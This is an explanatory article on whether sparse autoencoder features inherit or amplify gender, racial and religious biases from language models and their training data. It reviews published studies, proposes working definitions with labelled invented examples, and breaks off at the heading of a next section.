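# Do sparse autoencoder features inherit and amplify biases from the language model and its training data?

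## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would it mean for one to inherit or amplify a bias?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a short list of active parts, or "features", that people can name, such as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge or one for errors in computer code. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use features to find out what a model represents, to watch for it while the model runs, and to change the output by turning a feature up or down. Some of the concepts they look for describe people, such as gender, race, first language or occupation. Language models learn associations about such groups from their training text. Features might inherit these associations, and training the autoencoder might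 amplify them.

### From activations to labelled features

A language model splits text into tokens, roughly words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in experiments, that vector has 512 entries, and a single entry seldom means anything by itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from one proposed explanation for this, called superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm because only a few concepts are present in any one stretch of text.

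The autoencoder tries to recover those directions without anyone telling it which concepts to look for. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation $h$ from the base model (the model under study) and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ is a direction to compare with $h$, and the ReLU function turns negative results into zeros. The entries of $z$ are the latents. There are usually many more of them than there are entries in $h$: Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, which is 64 for every dimension. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as

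$$\hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

Each latent has a direction it reads, its row in the encoder, and a direction it writes, its column in the decoder. The trained autoencoder, seen as a set of these directions, is called a dictionary. The reconstruction error, $h - \hat h$, is the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

Training lowers the loss

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

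The squared error penalizes poor reconstruction. The second term adds up the latents' values and pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts relative to the first. Training could lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser by shrinking them and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. Muhamed and colleagues prevent this by fixing every column's length at one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its column.

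The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that the penalty on $z$ only approximates L0 and also shrinks every active latent towards zero. Their TopK variant keeps the $k$ largest latents, zeroes the rest and drops the penalty, so the loss is just the squared error and the designer sets L0 directly. They scaled this method up to an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with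 the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. The reconstructions evidently omit information that GPT-4 uses to predict text, which could include a bias.

Neither loss measures meaning. A latent is given a meaning afterwards, when a person or another language model labels it, and only then is it a feature in the sense of "the gender feature". Cunningham and colleagues use a standard method for this. They collect passages on which a latent is active, ask a language model to describe what the passages share, and then have a model use the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, and it can be low. The label "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and the label for the next latent in the list scored −0.11.

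A label can also score well and be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The much broader label "stop" still scored highly because the scoring method barely penalized descriptions that covered too much. Templeton and colleagues separate two properties that matter for bias: specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active, and sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active when the concept is present. They found sensitivity harder to measure. A latent labeled "nurse" that was active only on nurses but missed half of the male ones would pass a test of specificity perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis to test on unseen passages and near misses.

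### The 2024 warning

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed and colleagues train a general dictionary further on text from a chosen subdomain, so that it gains latents for concepts it would otherwise miss because they are too rare. The claim at issue appears in the paper's closing ethics statement, under the heading "Bias Amplification". They write that biases in the underlying model and its training data can be "inherited and potentially amplified" by these specialised dictionaries, "even when tailored to focus on specific subdomains or sensitive attributes". They recommend choosing data carefully, using methods to detect and reduce bias while training both the model and the dictionary, and continuing to monitor the features.

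Muhamed and colleagues published the paper in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The paragraph in its ethics statement reports no experiment or number. The paper's results mainly measure how well the dictionaries capture rare concepts and how far editing them stops an occupation classifier from relying on gender. A separate passage on limitations adds a narrower concern, that the dictionary may take on biases from the seed data, the few examples that guide the search for subdomain text, if those examples are poor or unrepresentative. An ethics statement can reasonably raise untested concerns, so the lack of a measurement is not a fault in the paper, but it does mean that the sentence can be cited only as a hypothesis.

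### Where a bias can enter

Several steps lie between a web page and a labelled feature, and the warning runs some of them together.

A language model can inherit bias from its pretraining corpus. *Position* (2026), which urges AI researchers to study how models change during training, cites well-known examples, including word embeddings that tied occupations to genders. The base model can then amplify the bias it inherits. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared text generated by OLMo 7B with the model's training data and found that the base version made women's under-representation across occupations worse. Instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow requests, reduced the effect.

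The dictionary corpus is the text that the base model processes while the autoencoder trains on its activations, and it may or may not resemble the pretraining data. For one set of experiments, Muhamed and colleagues started from a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2b whose corpus was OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Templeton and colleagues used a mixture very similar to Claude's pretraining data. They found that chemical elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The two datasets were so similar that the researchers could not tell whether frequency in the dictionary corpus or in the pretraining data was responsible.

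The training objective may also be a source of bias. It averages error over tokens, so a latent for a common concept lowers the loss more often than one for a rare concept. When a dictionary has too few latents for all the concepts in the activations, optimizing for reconstruction can make a latent mix in part of a correlated concept that has no latent of its own (hedging). Optimizing for sparsity can stop a general latent from activating on cases that a more specific latent covers (absorption). Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which doesn't ensure that the dictionary recovers a particular structure in the activations.

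Labels can also introduce bias, because a language model with its own associations writes them from a handful of passages. Muhamed and colleagues showed their labelling model the ten passages that activated each latent most strongly. If nine of the ten happen to concern women, "nurse" and "female nurse" fit about equally well, and the choice between them may depend on the labelling model's associations.

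The last stage is use, when someone decides how active a latent must be to count as "on", which latents to monitor and which to edit. The ethics statement also mentions that a person could deliberately manipulate features for gender, race or political affiliation to make a bias worse.

A bias that comes from the sparse autoencoder itself must come from the data it was trained on, its training objective, or the labels given to its features. Training a better sparse autoencoder will not remove a bias in the base model, and relabeling features will not undo the effects of the training objective.

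### A latent for gender is not yet a bias

A model needs to represent gender to get pronouns right, so finding a latent for gender, or even for sexism, in a dictionary is weak evidence of bias. Templeton and colleagues found features for slurs and subtler prejudice in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into their existence alone, because a model can represent the concept of lying without itself lying.

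Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) conclude in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* that "an attribute being encoded is not in itself evidence of bias". They studied two neural networks that grade the spoken English of second-language learners. For each speaker attribute, they trained a linear classifier on the activations, took the direction that separates one group from the other, and tested whether moving along that direction raises the predicted grade. In the network that takes audio as input, the classifier distinguished women from men with 85% accuracy at one layer, but moving along that direction left the grade almost unchanged.

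A good dictionary will therefore sometimes reproduce the model's biases. If the base model represents "nurse" more strongly in a passage about a woman than in an otherwise identical passage about a man, the dictionary's features should show the same difference. This inheritance is useful to an auditor who wants to measure the model's biases, but it becomes a problem when someone builds a classifier or filter on the features and assumes they are neutral.

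A dictionary may show no sign of a bias because it fails to capture one that the model has. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The approval rates were nearly the same, 27.13% and 27.27%, but the average difference between the two sets of activations grew layer by layer. When they added that difference to the activations for approved applications with White names (a technique called steering), at full strength and in the middle layers, almost all of the approvals turned into denials. They then looked for the difference in Gemma Scope 2, a set of ready-made dictionaries for the model, by ranking latents according to how strongly their activity varied with race, but none of the top latents had a racial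 meaning.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information is spread over many latents, or that dictionaries of some 16,000 latents are too small to isolate it. A third possibility is that some latents did respond differently to the two sets of names but had no label connecting them with race. A test of activity alone might then have found a difference where a search through labels found nothing. So a definition of inherited bias should be based on what a latent does, and its label should be considered separately.

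### Where the word "amplification" comes from

The standard measure of bias amplification comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, counted how often each activity in a set of training photographs went with a man or with a woman, and then counted again in the predictions of a model trained on those photographs. Their bias score for an activity $o$ and a gender $g$ is a simple share,

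$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')},$$

where $c$ is the number of times the two occur together. Women had a share of 0.66 in cooking in the training set and 0.84 in the predictions. Averaging such changes over the pairs that the training data already favoured gives the mean bias amplification, which came to 0.050 for activities.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this score. It mixes two errors, guessing the activity from the person's gender and guessing the gender from the activity. For example, the 2017 model predicted men too often in pictures with keyboards but predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, although the score had made it seem to tie keyboards more closely to men. The score also depends on the model's decision threshold. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%, and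 when Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold to correct this, measured amplification on the object-recognition task fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

Their replacement measures each direction separately. A positive value means that the model exaggerates the bias in its training labels, and a negative value means that it reduces that bias. Zero means only that the predictions are as biased as the labels. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) applied the measure in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* to images that they had split into two artificial groups by inverting some of them. This let them set the correlation between group and class exactly. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners' work, uses a simpler version that subtracts the gap between groups in the labelled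 data from the gap in the model's scores.

All of these compare a model with its training data. A dictionary is trained on the base model's activations, so the corresponding comparison is between the dictionary and the base model.

### Inherited, amplified, introduced, weakened

The ethics statement leaves "inherited" and "amplified" undefined. The definitions below are working definitions and come from no published source.

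Suppose a concept, such as being a nurse, is equally present in two sets of texts, one about women and one about men. We can measure the concept in the model's raw activations with a dense probe, a simple classifier trained on the whole activation vector $h$. The association gap in the model, $G_M$, is the probe's average reading on the texts about women minus its average on the texts about men. The association gap in the dictionary, $G_D$, is the same difference for the latent that is supposed to represent the concept, measured on the same scale.

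- The bias is inherited if $G_M$ is clearly not zero and $G_D$ is about equal to it.
- It is amplified if $G_D$ has the same sign as $G_M$ and is larger in size.
- It is introduced if $G_M$ is about zero and $G_D$ is not.
- It is weakened if $G_D$ is smaller in size than a non-zero $G_M$, down to and including zero.

A gap that changes sign fits none of the four and deserves a report of its own.

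The condition that the concept be equally present matters because groups can differ in the concept itself. In the speaking tests that Labroo and colleagues analysed, human examiners scored Dutch speakers 0.82 points higher than everyone else on a six-point scale. A grader that gives Dutch speakers higher marks is therefore partly right, and a raw difference between groups would mix skill with prejudice.

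A probe and a latent produce numbers in different units, so their readings have to be put on the same scale before they can be compared. One way to do this is to fit a curve that turns each reading into a probability that the concept is present. Gao and colleagues do something close to this when they fit a one-variable logistic regression to each latent for 61 yes-or-no tasks. The texts used for fitting should contain as many male nurses as female ones, or the probe may learn to treat being a woman as evidence of being a nurse.

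Even then, two distortions remain. A noisy latent yields probabilities bunched around the middle, which shrinks $G_D$ and makes a merely bad detector look like one that weakens bias. The cut-off in ReLU or TopK can instead exaggerate a difference. If the women's texts fall just above it and the men's just below, a slight difference in the model turns the latent on for one group and off for the other. Thresholds raise the same problem in *Directional Bias Amplification*. Wang and Russakovsky also urge confidence intervals, because equally accurate models from different training runs can differ noticeably in fairness, so "about equal" should mean equal within such an interval.

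Labroo and colleagues published a case that resembles weakening, although they measured influence on the grade rather than an association gap. Their scale runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means that a direction has no effect on the grade and lower values mean that the grade rises along it. In the second layer of the transcript grader, which had only 20 dimensions, the direction for Dutch speakers scored 0.52 when they learned it from raw activations. When they learned it through a TopK dictionary and translated it back, it scored 0.92, so most of the measured effect disappeared. In a layer of the audio grader with 2,048 dimensions, the two readings agreed at 0.96, so dictionaries do not weaken every such signal.

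A gap that disappears from a latent has gone somewhere. Suppose the probe reads the concept along a direction $w$. Before any conversion to probabilities,

$$w\cdot h = w\cdot\hat h + w\cdot(h-\hat h),$$

so the model's gap is exactly the gap in the reconstruction plus the gap in the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction has kept the gap, other latents are carrying it. If it has not, the gap lies in the part of the activation that the dictionary discards. The same line marks the limit of a reassuring property of the older measure. Wang and Russakovsky note that a classifier with perfect accuracy cannot amplify bias. A dictionary with perfect reconstruction likewise preserves every gap that a linear probe can read, but only in the reconstruction as a whole. Any single latent may still exaggerate.

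An invented example illustrates the verdicts. It uses short biographies of hospital staff that never name the person's job, so "nurse" is equally unstated for women and for men. In similar biographies from the pretraining corpus that do go on to name the job, 60% of the women and 40% of the men are nurses, a gap of 0.20. The dense probe on the base model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.65 for women and 0.35 for men, so $G_M$ is 0.30. Dictionaries A, B and C belong to this model, and D belongs to an instruction-tuned version whose own gap is 0.05. The last row concerns a different concept, working nights, which is unrelated to gender in both the corpus and the model.

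| Invented case | Gap in corpus | $G_M$ | $G_D$ | Verdict against the model | Verdict against the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "nurse" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | inherited | amplified |
| B, "nurse" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | amplified | amplified |
| C, "nurse" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | weakened | amplified |
| D, "nurse" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | amplified | inherited |
| A, "works nights" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | introduced | introduced |

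Dictionary C shows more bias than the corpus but less than the model it describes. The base model amplified the bias, so comparing the dictionary only with the corpus would wrongly attribute the amplification to the dictionary. *How far can bias go?* finds that OLMo's base version exaggerates the bias in its training data, which suggests that such cases will occur in practice. Dictionary D matches the corpus but overstates the model's bias, because tuning had removed most of the gap from the model. Someone who read D's latents would conclude that the tuning had failed.

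We can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether a gap of 0.20 is itself objectionable. A reader who guesses "nurse" more often for women in this hospital will be right more often than chance, but the same guess in a system that sorts job applications would be discrimination.

### The coverage gap

A dictionary can also be unfair by describing some groups of people worse than others, which association gaps don't measure. The coverage gap is the difference between groups in how well the dictionary reconstructs activations from texts about them, or detects concepts related to them. If the reconstruction error is 15% of the variance on texts about one group and 25% on texts about another, the coverage gap is ten percentage points, even if every association gap is zero.

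Templeton and colleagues documented uneven coverage of London boroughs and chemical elements. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. As a rough rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working latents before a concept that appears once in a billion tokens gets its own latent. By that rule, the names, dialects and customs of a group that seldom appears in the dictionary's training data should be among the first concepts to lack latents. This is an inference from boroughs and elements, and measuring it for groups of people is a separate task.

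The lack of a dedicated latent does not prove that the information is missing. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for New York State could specify together. So the two ways of measuring coverage can disagree, and the disagreement is useful. Suppose the "nurse" latent does not activate on most male nurses. Detection will then be worse for men and $G_D$ will be large, since both reflect the same failure to activate. If the reconstruction error is no higher for male nurses than for female nurses, some other latent is representing the men, as happens in absorption. A monitor that uses only the "nurse" latent will then miss men whom the dictionary as a whole represents as well as it represents women.

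## Do the features carry biases from the model and its corpus?

The base model has to learn a bias from its pretraining corpus before a dictionary can pick it up from the model. OLMo 7B is a good model for studying that first step because its developers published its whole corpus, Dolma. *How far can bias go?* sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted how often the occupation appeared in the same sentence as gendered words such as "she" or "uncle". Only 28 of the 220 occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

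They then had three versions of OLMo write about the same occupations and collected more than three million responses. The base version continued openings such as "On a typical day, the nurse". Their stereotype score is the average distance between an occupation's female share and one half. The corpus scored 0.25, equivalent to a 75–25 split between the genders, and the base model scored 0.35, or 85–15. On average, women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's text than in the corpus.

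Some of that difference may come from how the researchers counted. For the corpus, they counted co-occurrences within sentences. For the model, they counted whole texts and discarded any that mentioned both genders. If 40% of an occupation's gendered words were female and each text had three such words, chosen independently, 6% of texts would have only female words and 22% only male words. Discarding the mixed texts would therefore reduce women's share to 23%. Real texts are mostly about one person, so the distortion should be smaller, but it is in the same direction as the reported amplification.

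Instruction tuning moved women's share the other way, to 10.5 points above the corpus, and further training on preferred and rejected answers raised it to 27.1 points. This last version's stereotype score, which ignores direction, was 0.25, the same as the corpus's, although the model over-represented women in most occupations. The tuned versions answered questions while the base version completed sentences, so the prompts may explain part of the change. Still, researchers often apply a dictionary trained on a base model to its tuned version, and these results suggest that the two models can differ a lot in bias.

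### A model trained on 37 novels

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small eight-layer GPT on 37 novels by ten women, from Frances Burney to George Eliot. The corpus has about 7.6 million tokens, which is small enough to know well. They used the same novels to train one TopK dictionary for each layer, keeping 50 latents active. Any association in the latents must therefore come from the novels or from the training procedure. A dictionary trained on the same network with random weights would help to separate the two.

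To find out what the latents respond to, Mahran and Simbeck put together 665 short prompts and labelled them with 11 concepts: male, female, family, marriage, love, emotion, duty, class, society, wealth and scandal. They scored each latent on each concept by average precision. This measure ranks the prompts by how active the latent is and rewards the latent for putting the concept's prompts near the top:

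$$AP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{i}{r_i}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts with the concept and $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th such prompt. If three prompts concern marriage and they rank first, second and fifth, the score is $(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3$, or 0.87. A latent unrelated to marriage would score roughly the share of prompts that concern marriage.

A latent's primary concept is the one it detects best, and many latents also have a secondary concept. Polarity measures how much better a latent detects its primary concept than its secondary one. It is 100% for a latent with no secondary concept and falls towards 0% as the two detection scores converge. Average polarity was 41% at layer 2 and about 22% in the last two layers, so latents deeper in the model mixed concepts more.

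Mahran and Simbeck drew a network for each layer, linking two concepts if some latents detect both. Gender, family and marriage formed a cluster in every layer. By layer 8, marriage also had strong links to society and wealth, but its link to love remained weak. They argue that this matches the novels, which often treat marriage as an economic arrangement and love as unstable. One of their examples is the character in *Pride and Prejudice* who accepts a proposal for financial security.

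The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of these novels end with a couple marrying for love, so a strong link would have been just as easy to explain. The weak link may also reflect how few latents had love as their primary concept, and those few were not very selective. A link is a count of shared latents, so a concept with few latents will tend to have weak links to everything. The prompts could also have produced the same pattern, whatever the novels contained, if those about marriage often mentioned wives and families but seldom love. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that their results depend on the prompts and on subjective labels.

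They also claim that the model encodes "male" more purely than "female". On their reading, male latents tend to detect only maleness, while "female" is a hub connected to nearly every other concept. Their own counts do not support this as a general statement:

| Primary concept | Latents | With no secondary concept | Share | Average polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male | 74 | 6 | 8.1% | 0.30 |
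| female | 121 | 10 | 8.3% | 0.27 |
| marriage | 80 | 7 | 8.8% | 0.28 |
| society | 77 | 2 | 2.6% | 0.29 |

The shares for male and female are nearly equal, and there are more pure female latents than pure male ones. "Female" also has 121 latents that could link to other concepts, compared with 74 for "male", so it would have more links even if the two behaved identically. A claim about the strongest detectors does hold up. Six of the top seven in the study are male, and the best of them, at layer 6, has an average precision of 0.74 and no secondary concept.

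Mahran and Simbeck suggest that this reflects novels written from women's point of view, with men as objects of description, but they call the idea speculative. Training the same model on novels by men would test it, but the study has no contrasting corpus. The study also doesn't count how often the concepts occur together in the novels, which would be easy to do for 7.6 million tokens. Without those counts, we can't tell whether marriage is tied to women more closely in the latents than in the novels. Finally, the study has no dense probe on the raw activations, scored on the same 665 prompts. Without one, mixed latents in the late layers could mean either that the model itself blends the concepts there or that the dictionary fails to separate them.

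### What latents in larger models respond to

In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, the same two researchers (Simbeck and Mahran, 2025) looked for religious stereotypes in models that other people had trained. They used ready-made dictionaries for GPT-2 small, three Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B through Neuronpedia, a public website that shows which latents a text activates and which other texts activate those latents. For each of five religions, they put 12 or 13 words into a fixed frame, such as "This is a church", and stored the 20 most active latents for every sentence. They did the same with 12 violent words, such as "terrorist", "bomb" and "massacre", and counted the latents that each religion shared with the violent words.

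Islam shared the most latents with the violent words in all five models. In Gemma-2-2B it shared 45, while the other religions shared 36 or 37. Simbeck and Mahran divide each count by the model's average over the religions and multiply by 100, which gives Islam an index between 109 and 122. But Islam led by only one latent in Llama (12, against 11 for three of the others) and in the instruction-tuned Gemma (28, against 27 for Judaism).

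The agreement between models is better evidence than any one count. If the religions were interchangeable and the models independent, Islam would come first in all five about once in 3,000 attempts. But three of the models belong to one family and all five were given the same word lists, so agreement by chance is much more likely than that. Simbeck and Mahran report no significance test.

The frame also inflates the overlap. Every sentence begins with "This is", so latents that respond to those words will count as shared between religion and violence. In Gemma-2-9B, Christianity, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism each shared exactly 17 latents with the violent words, which looks like a minimum set by the frame. Sentences such as "This is a table" would have measured that minimum. The figures for this model, which has the highest index of the five, are also inconsistent. The religious sentences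 together supposedly activated only 18 different latents, yet Islam alone shared 22 with violence.

In a second analysis, Simbeck and Mahran collected the texts on which the religion latents were most active and searched them for 12 words such as "crime", "attack" and "radical". Islam had the highest share of texts with these words in the three Gemma models. Hinduism had the highest share in GPT-2 small (7.13%, against 6.88% for Islam) and in Llama (4.44%), where Buddhism was also slightly ahead of Islam. By a rough calculation that treats the texts as independent, Islam's lead is about one standard error in Gemma-2-2B (2.02% against 1.87%) and more than four in the instruction-tuned Gemma (3.46% against 2.65%). The real uncertainty is larger in both cases, because one latent contributes many texts.

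Shares also differ more between models than between religions, ranging from 6.4% to 7.1% for GPT-2 small and from 1.7% to 2.0% for Gemma-2-2B. Simbeck and Mahran attribute the higher figures partly to GPT-2's small size. But they also list different corpora for the dictionaries: OpenWebText for GPT-2, and the Pile and SlimPajama, two other large text collections, for Gemma and Llama. If crime words are more common in OpenWebText, every religion will have a higher share in the GPT-2 results. Simbeck and Mahran don't report how common these words are in each corpus, so their results can't separate a bias in the model from the ordinary content of the texts.

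Some associations are also true. The texts associated Hinduism and Buddhism most strongly with Asia, and Islam with the Middle East. A latent that encodes where a religion's followers live reflects information from the corpus, but few people would call that a stereotype.

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried to select latents for stereotypes rather than for groups. They used short stories in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, each with a question about two people. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone, which can't be determined from the story. They compared each latent's activity on the stereotyped answer (here, "grandfather") with its activity on the other answer ("grandson"). For each social category and each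 place they examined in the model, they kept the three latents that best separated such pairs. They did this for three models, using four sets of dictionaries.

Of the 1,741 latents selected from the Llama-Scope dictionaries, only 139 (8%) had a ready-made label, and 123 of those labels matched the social category for which the latent was selected. It's unclear whether the matching latents concern stereotypes. When a question asks whether a grandfather or a grandson was uncomfortable with the phone, the two answers differ in age, so a latent for old people would be selected too, unless equally many questions ask who was comfortable. The labels do show that these dictionaries contain latents for categories such as age and disability, and that the activity of these latents differs between the stereotyped answer and the alternative.

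In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran discharge summaries from a Boston hospital through two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each note and trained a classifier on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, but in both models the classifier gave the most weight to a latent for African-American ethnicity. Using this latent alone to tell a randomly chosen Black patient from a randomly chosen white patient would give the right answer 63% of the time with the smaller model and 72% with the larger, compared with 50% for guessing.

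Both latents were strongly active on "Black" and "African American". They were also active on conditions more common among Black patients in the United States, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

The selection method explains part of this. A classifier that predicts race from hospital notes will favour latents that respond to differences between Black and white patients' notes. If incarceration comes up more often in one group's notes, for example, a latent that responds to it is more likely to be selected. But the method can only select existing latents, and these came from Gemma Scope, a general-purpose collection of pretrained dictionaries. Ahsan and Wallace's classifier therefore did not create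 the latent that combines race and cocaine, which must have come from something in Gemma or in the training of its dictionaries.

Ready-made labels were a poor guide to what the latents represented in these notes. Neuronpedia labels one latent in the smaller model "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but on hospital notes that latent responded to replaced heart valves and changed tubes. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model relabel the latents using clinical text.

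### Whether the latents affect what the model writes

A latent may be active on a stereotype without affecting the output, so researchers usually test for an effect by steering. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 with latents from Claude 3 Sonnet. Besides latents for racism, sexism and slurs, they found one that was active on discussions of gender imbalance at work, such as a remark that female nurses outnumber male ones by roughly ten to one. When they fixed this latent at a high value and asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", Claude favoured female pronouns and went on to discuss nursing's history as a women's profession. Templeton and colleagues describe the latent as awareness of gender bias, yet raising it led Claude to use the stereotyped pronoun.

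When researchers set a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its highest observed value, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers caution that this forces the model to do something its training taught it to resist, and is not evidence of what Claude normally writes. The experiment shows that such latents can influence the output, but it didn't compare groups, so we can't tell from it whether the dictionary inherited a bias from Claude.

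Ahsan and Wallace's steering experiment comes closer to that question. They gave the two Gemma models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked for the patient's race and whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Then they raised the latent for Black patients, by adding to it a fraction $\alpha$ of the strongest latent's activity:

$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max}.$$

The share of patients the model judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger. Raising a latent for white patients changed that share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor, so reading it would not have alerted a doctor to the bias.

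These effects are very large, but two design choices make them hard to interpret. Ahsan and Wallace chose $\alpha$ on 100 other summaries by weighing the number of "yes" answers against how unnatural the text became, which favours settings with a large effect. They also took the latents for Black patients from the middle layers and those for white patients from later layers, because the only middle-layer candidates for white patients also responded to phrases like "white blood cell". Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the difference in layers.

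A more basic problem is that the steering may add more than race. The latent responds to both "African American" and "incarceration", so raising it may make the model treat the patient as Black and as someone who has been in jail. That could increase the predicted risk of belligerence even in a model that drew no connection between race and violence. Adding a sentence about the patient's race to the summaries, without changing the latents, would show how much race alone changes the answer. Ahsan and Wallace do not report this test for belligerence.

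They did run that kind of test on other tasks. They wrote either "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a given condition. The odds of "yes" over "no" were higher for Black patients by about 16% for cocaine abuse, 20% for high blood pressure in pregnancy and 67% for uterine fibroids (converted from the reported differences in model scores). In cases where every patient should receive pain medication, the smaller model was more likely to offer it to Black patients and the larger one was less likely to. All these differences were statistically significant. So the models do have racial biases of their own on clinical notes, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the steering results.

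Ahsan and Wallace also tried switching the latents off. When they asked the models to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of the invented patients were Black. Setting the Black latent to zero reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. Zeroing the latent also reduced the share from 85% to 52% for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and from 99% to 73% for fibroids. They chose these conditions because the latent was strongly active on them, so these cases favour the intervention.

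The method hardly worked on real notes. Switching off every latent found for race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, changed the model's preference for "yes" or "no" by at most 2.9%. The gap between Black and white patients did not change in three of the five tasks and shrank only slightly in the other two. Switching off such latents in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tasks but overcorrected in the fifth, which was about cocaine.

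Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is spread across many clinical concepts when the model reads a realistic note. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a gap that is not in the race latents must be in other latents or in the reconstruction error. If they are right, an audit limited to latents labelled for race would miss most of the model's bias on realistic notes.

### Inherited or amplified?

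Biased associations are plainly visible in dictionaries, and some of the latents involved can change what a model writes. Whether the dictionary inherited an association or amplified it depends on a comparison with the base model. The studies measured the following:

| Study | In the pretraining corpus | In the base model | In the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far can bias go?* | gender and occupation counts | gender shares in generated text | nothing |
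| Mahran and Simbeck | nothing (corpus known) | nothing | latents shared by two concepts |
| Simbeck and Mahran | nothing | nothing | latents shared with violence, and crime words in their texts |
| Templeton and colleagues | nothing | text under steering | examples of activity |
| Ahsan and Wallace | nothing | answers when a note states race | activity on hospital notes |
| Tumurchuluun and colleagues | nothing | probes on raw activations | activity on paired answers |

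Only the last two rows have independent measurements of both the model and the dictionary, and in both rows the two measurements are of different things. Ahsan and Wallace measured the latents by their activity on words like "cocaine" and the model by its answers about diagnoses. Tumurchuluun and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison, because they trained a dense probe at every layer of the models whose latents they studied. The probes distinguished stereotyped answers from factual ones well, with peak scores between 0.85 and 0.90 where 1 is perfect, and performed at chance when the labels were shuffled. But the researchers scored the latents by how well each separated one answer from the other in stories that left the question open, so subtracting one set of scores from the other doesn't give the difference between $G_D$ and $G_M$.

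Suppose, for illustration, that the race latent in Gemma responds to "cocaine" half as strongly as to "African American". A researcher could find the model's own direction for race by comparing the raw activations for notes that differ only in the patient's stated race, and then measure the same ratio along that direction. If the ratio is also one half, the dictionary has inherited the association. If it is a tenth, the dictionary has amplified the association, and if it is zero, the dictionary has introduced it. The activity that Ahsan and Wallace published is compatible with all three.

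## What do the dictionary's own training data, random seed and architecture add?

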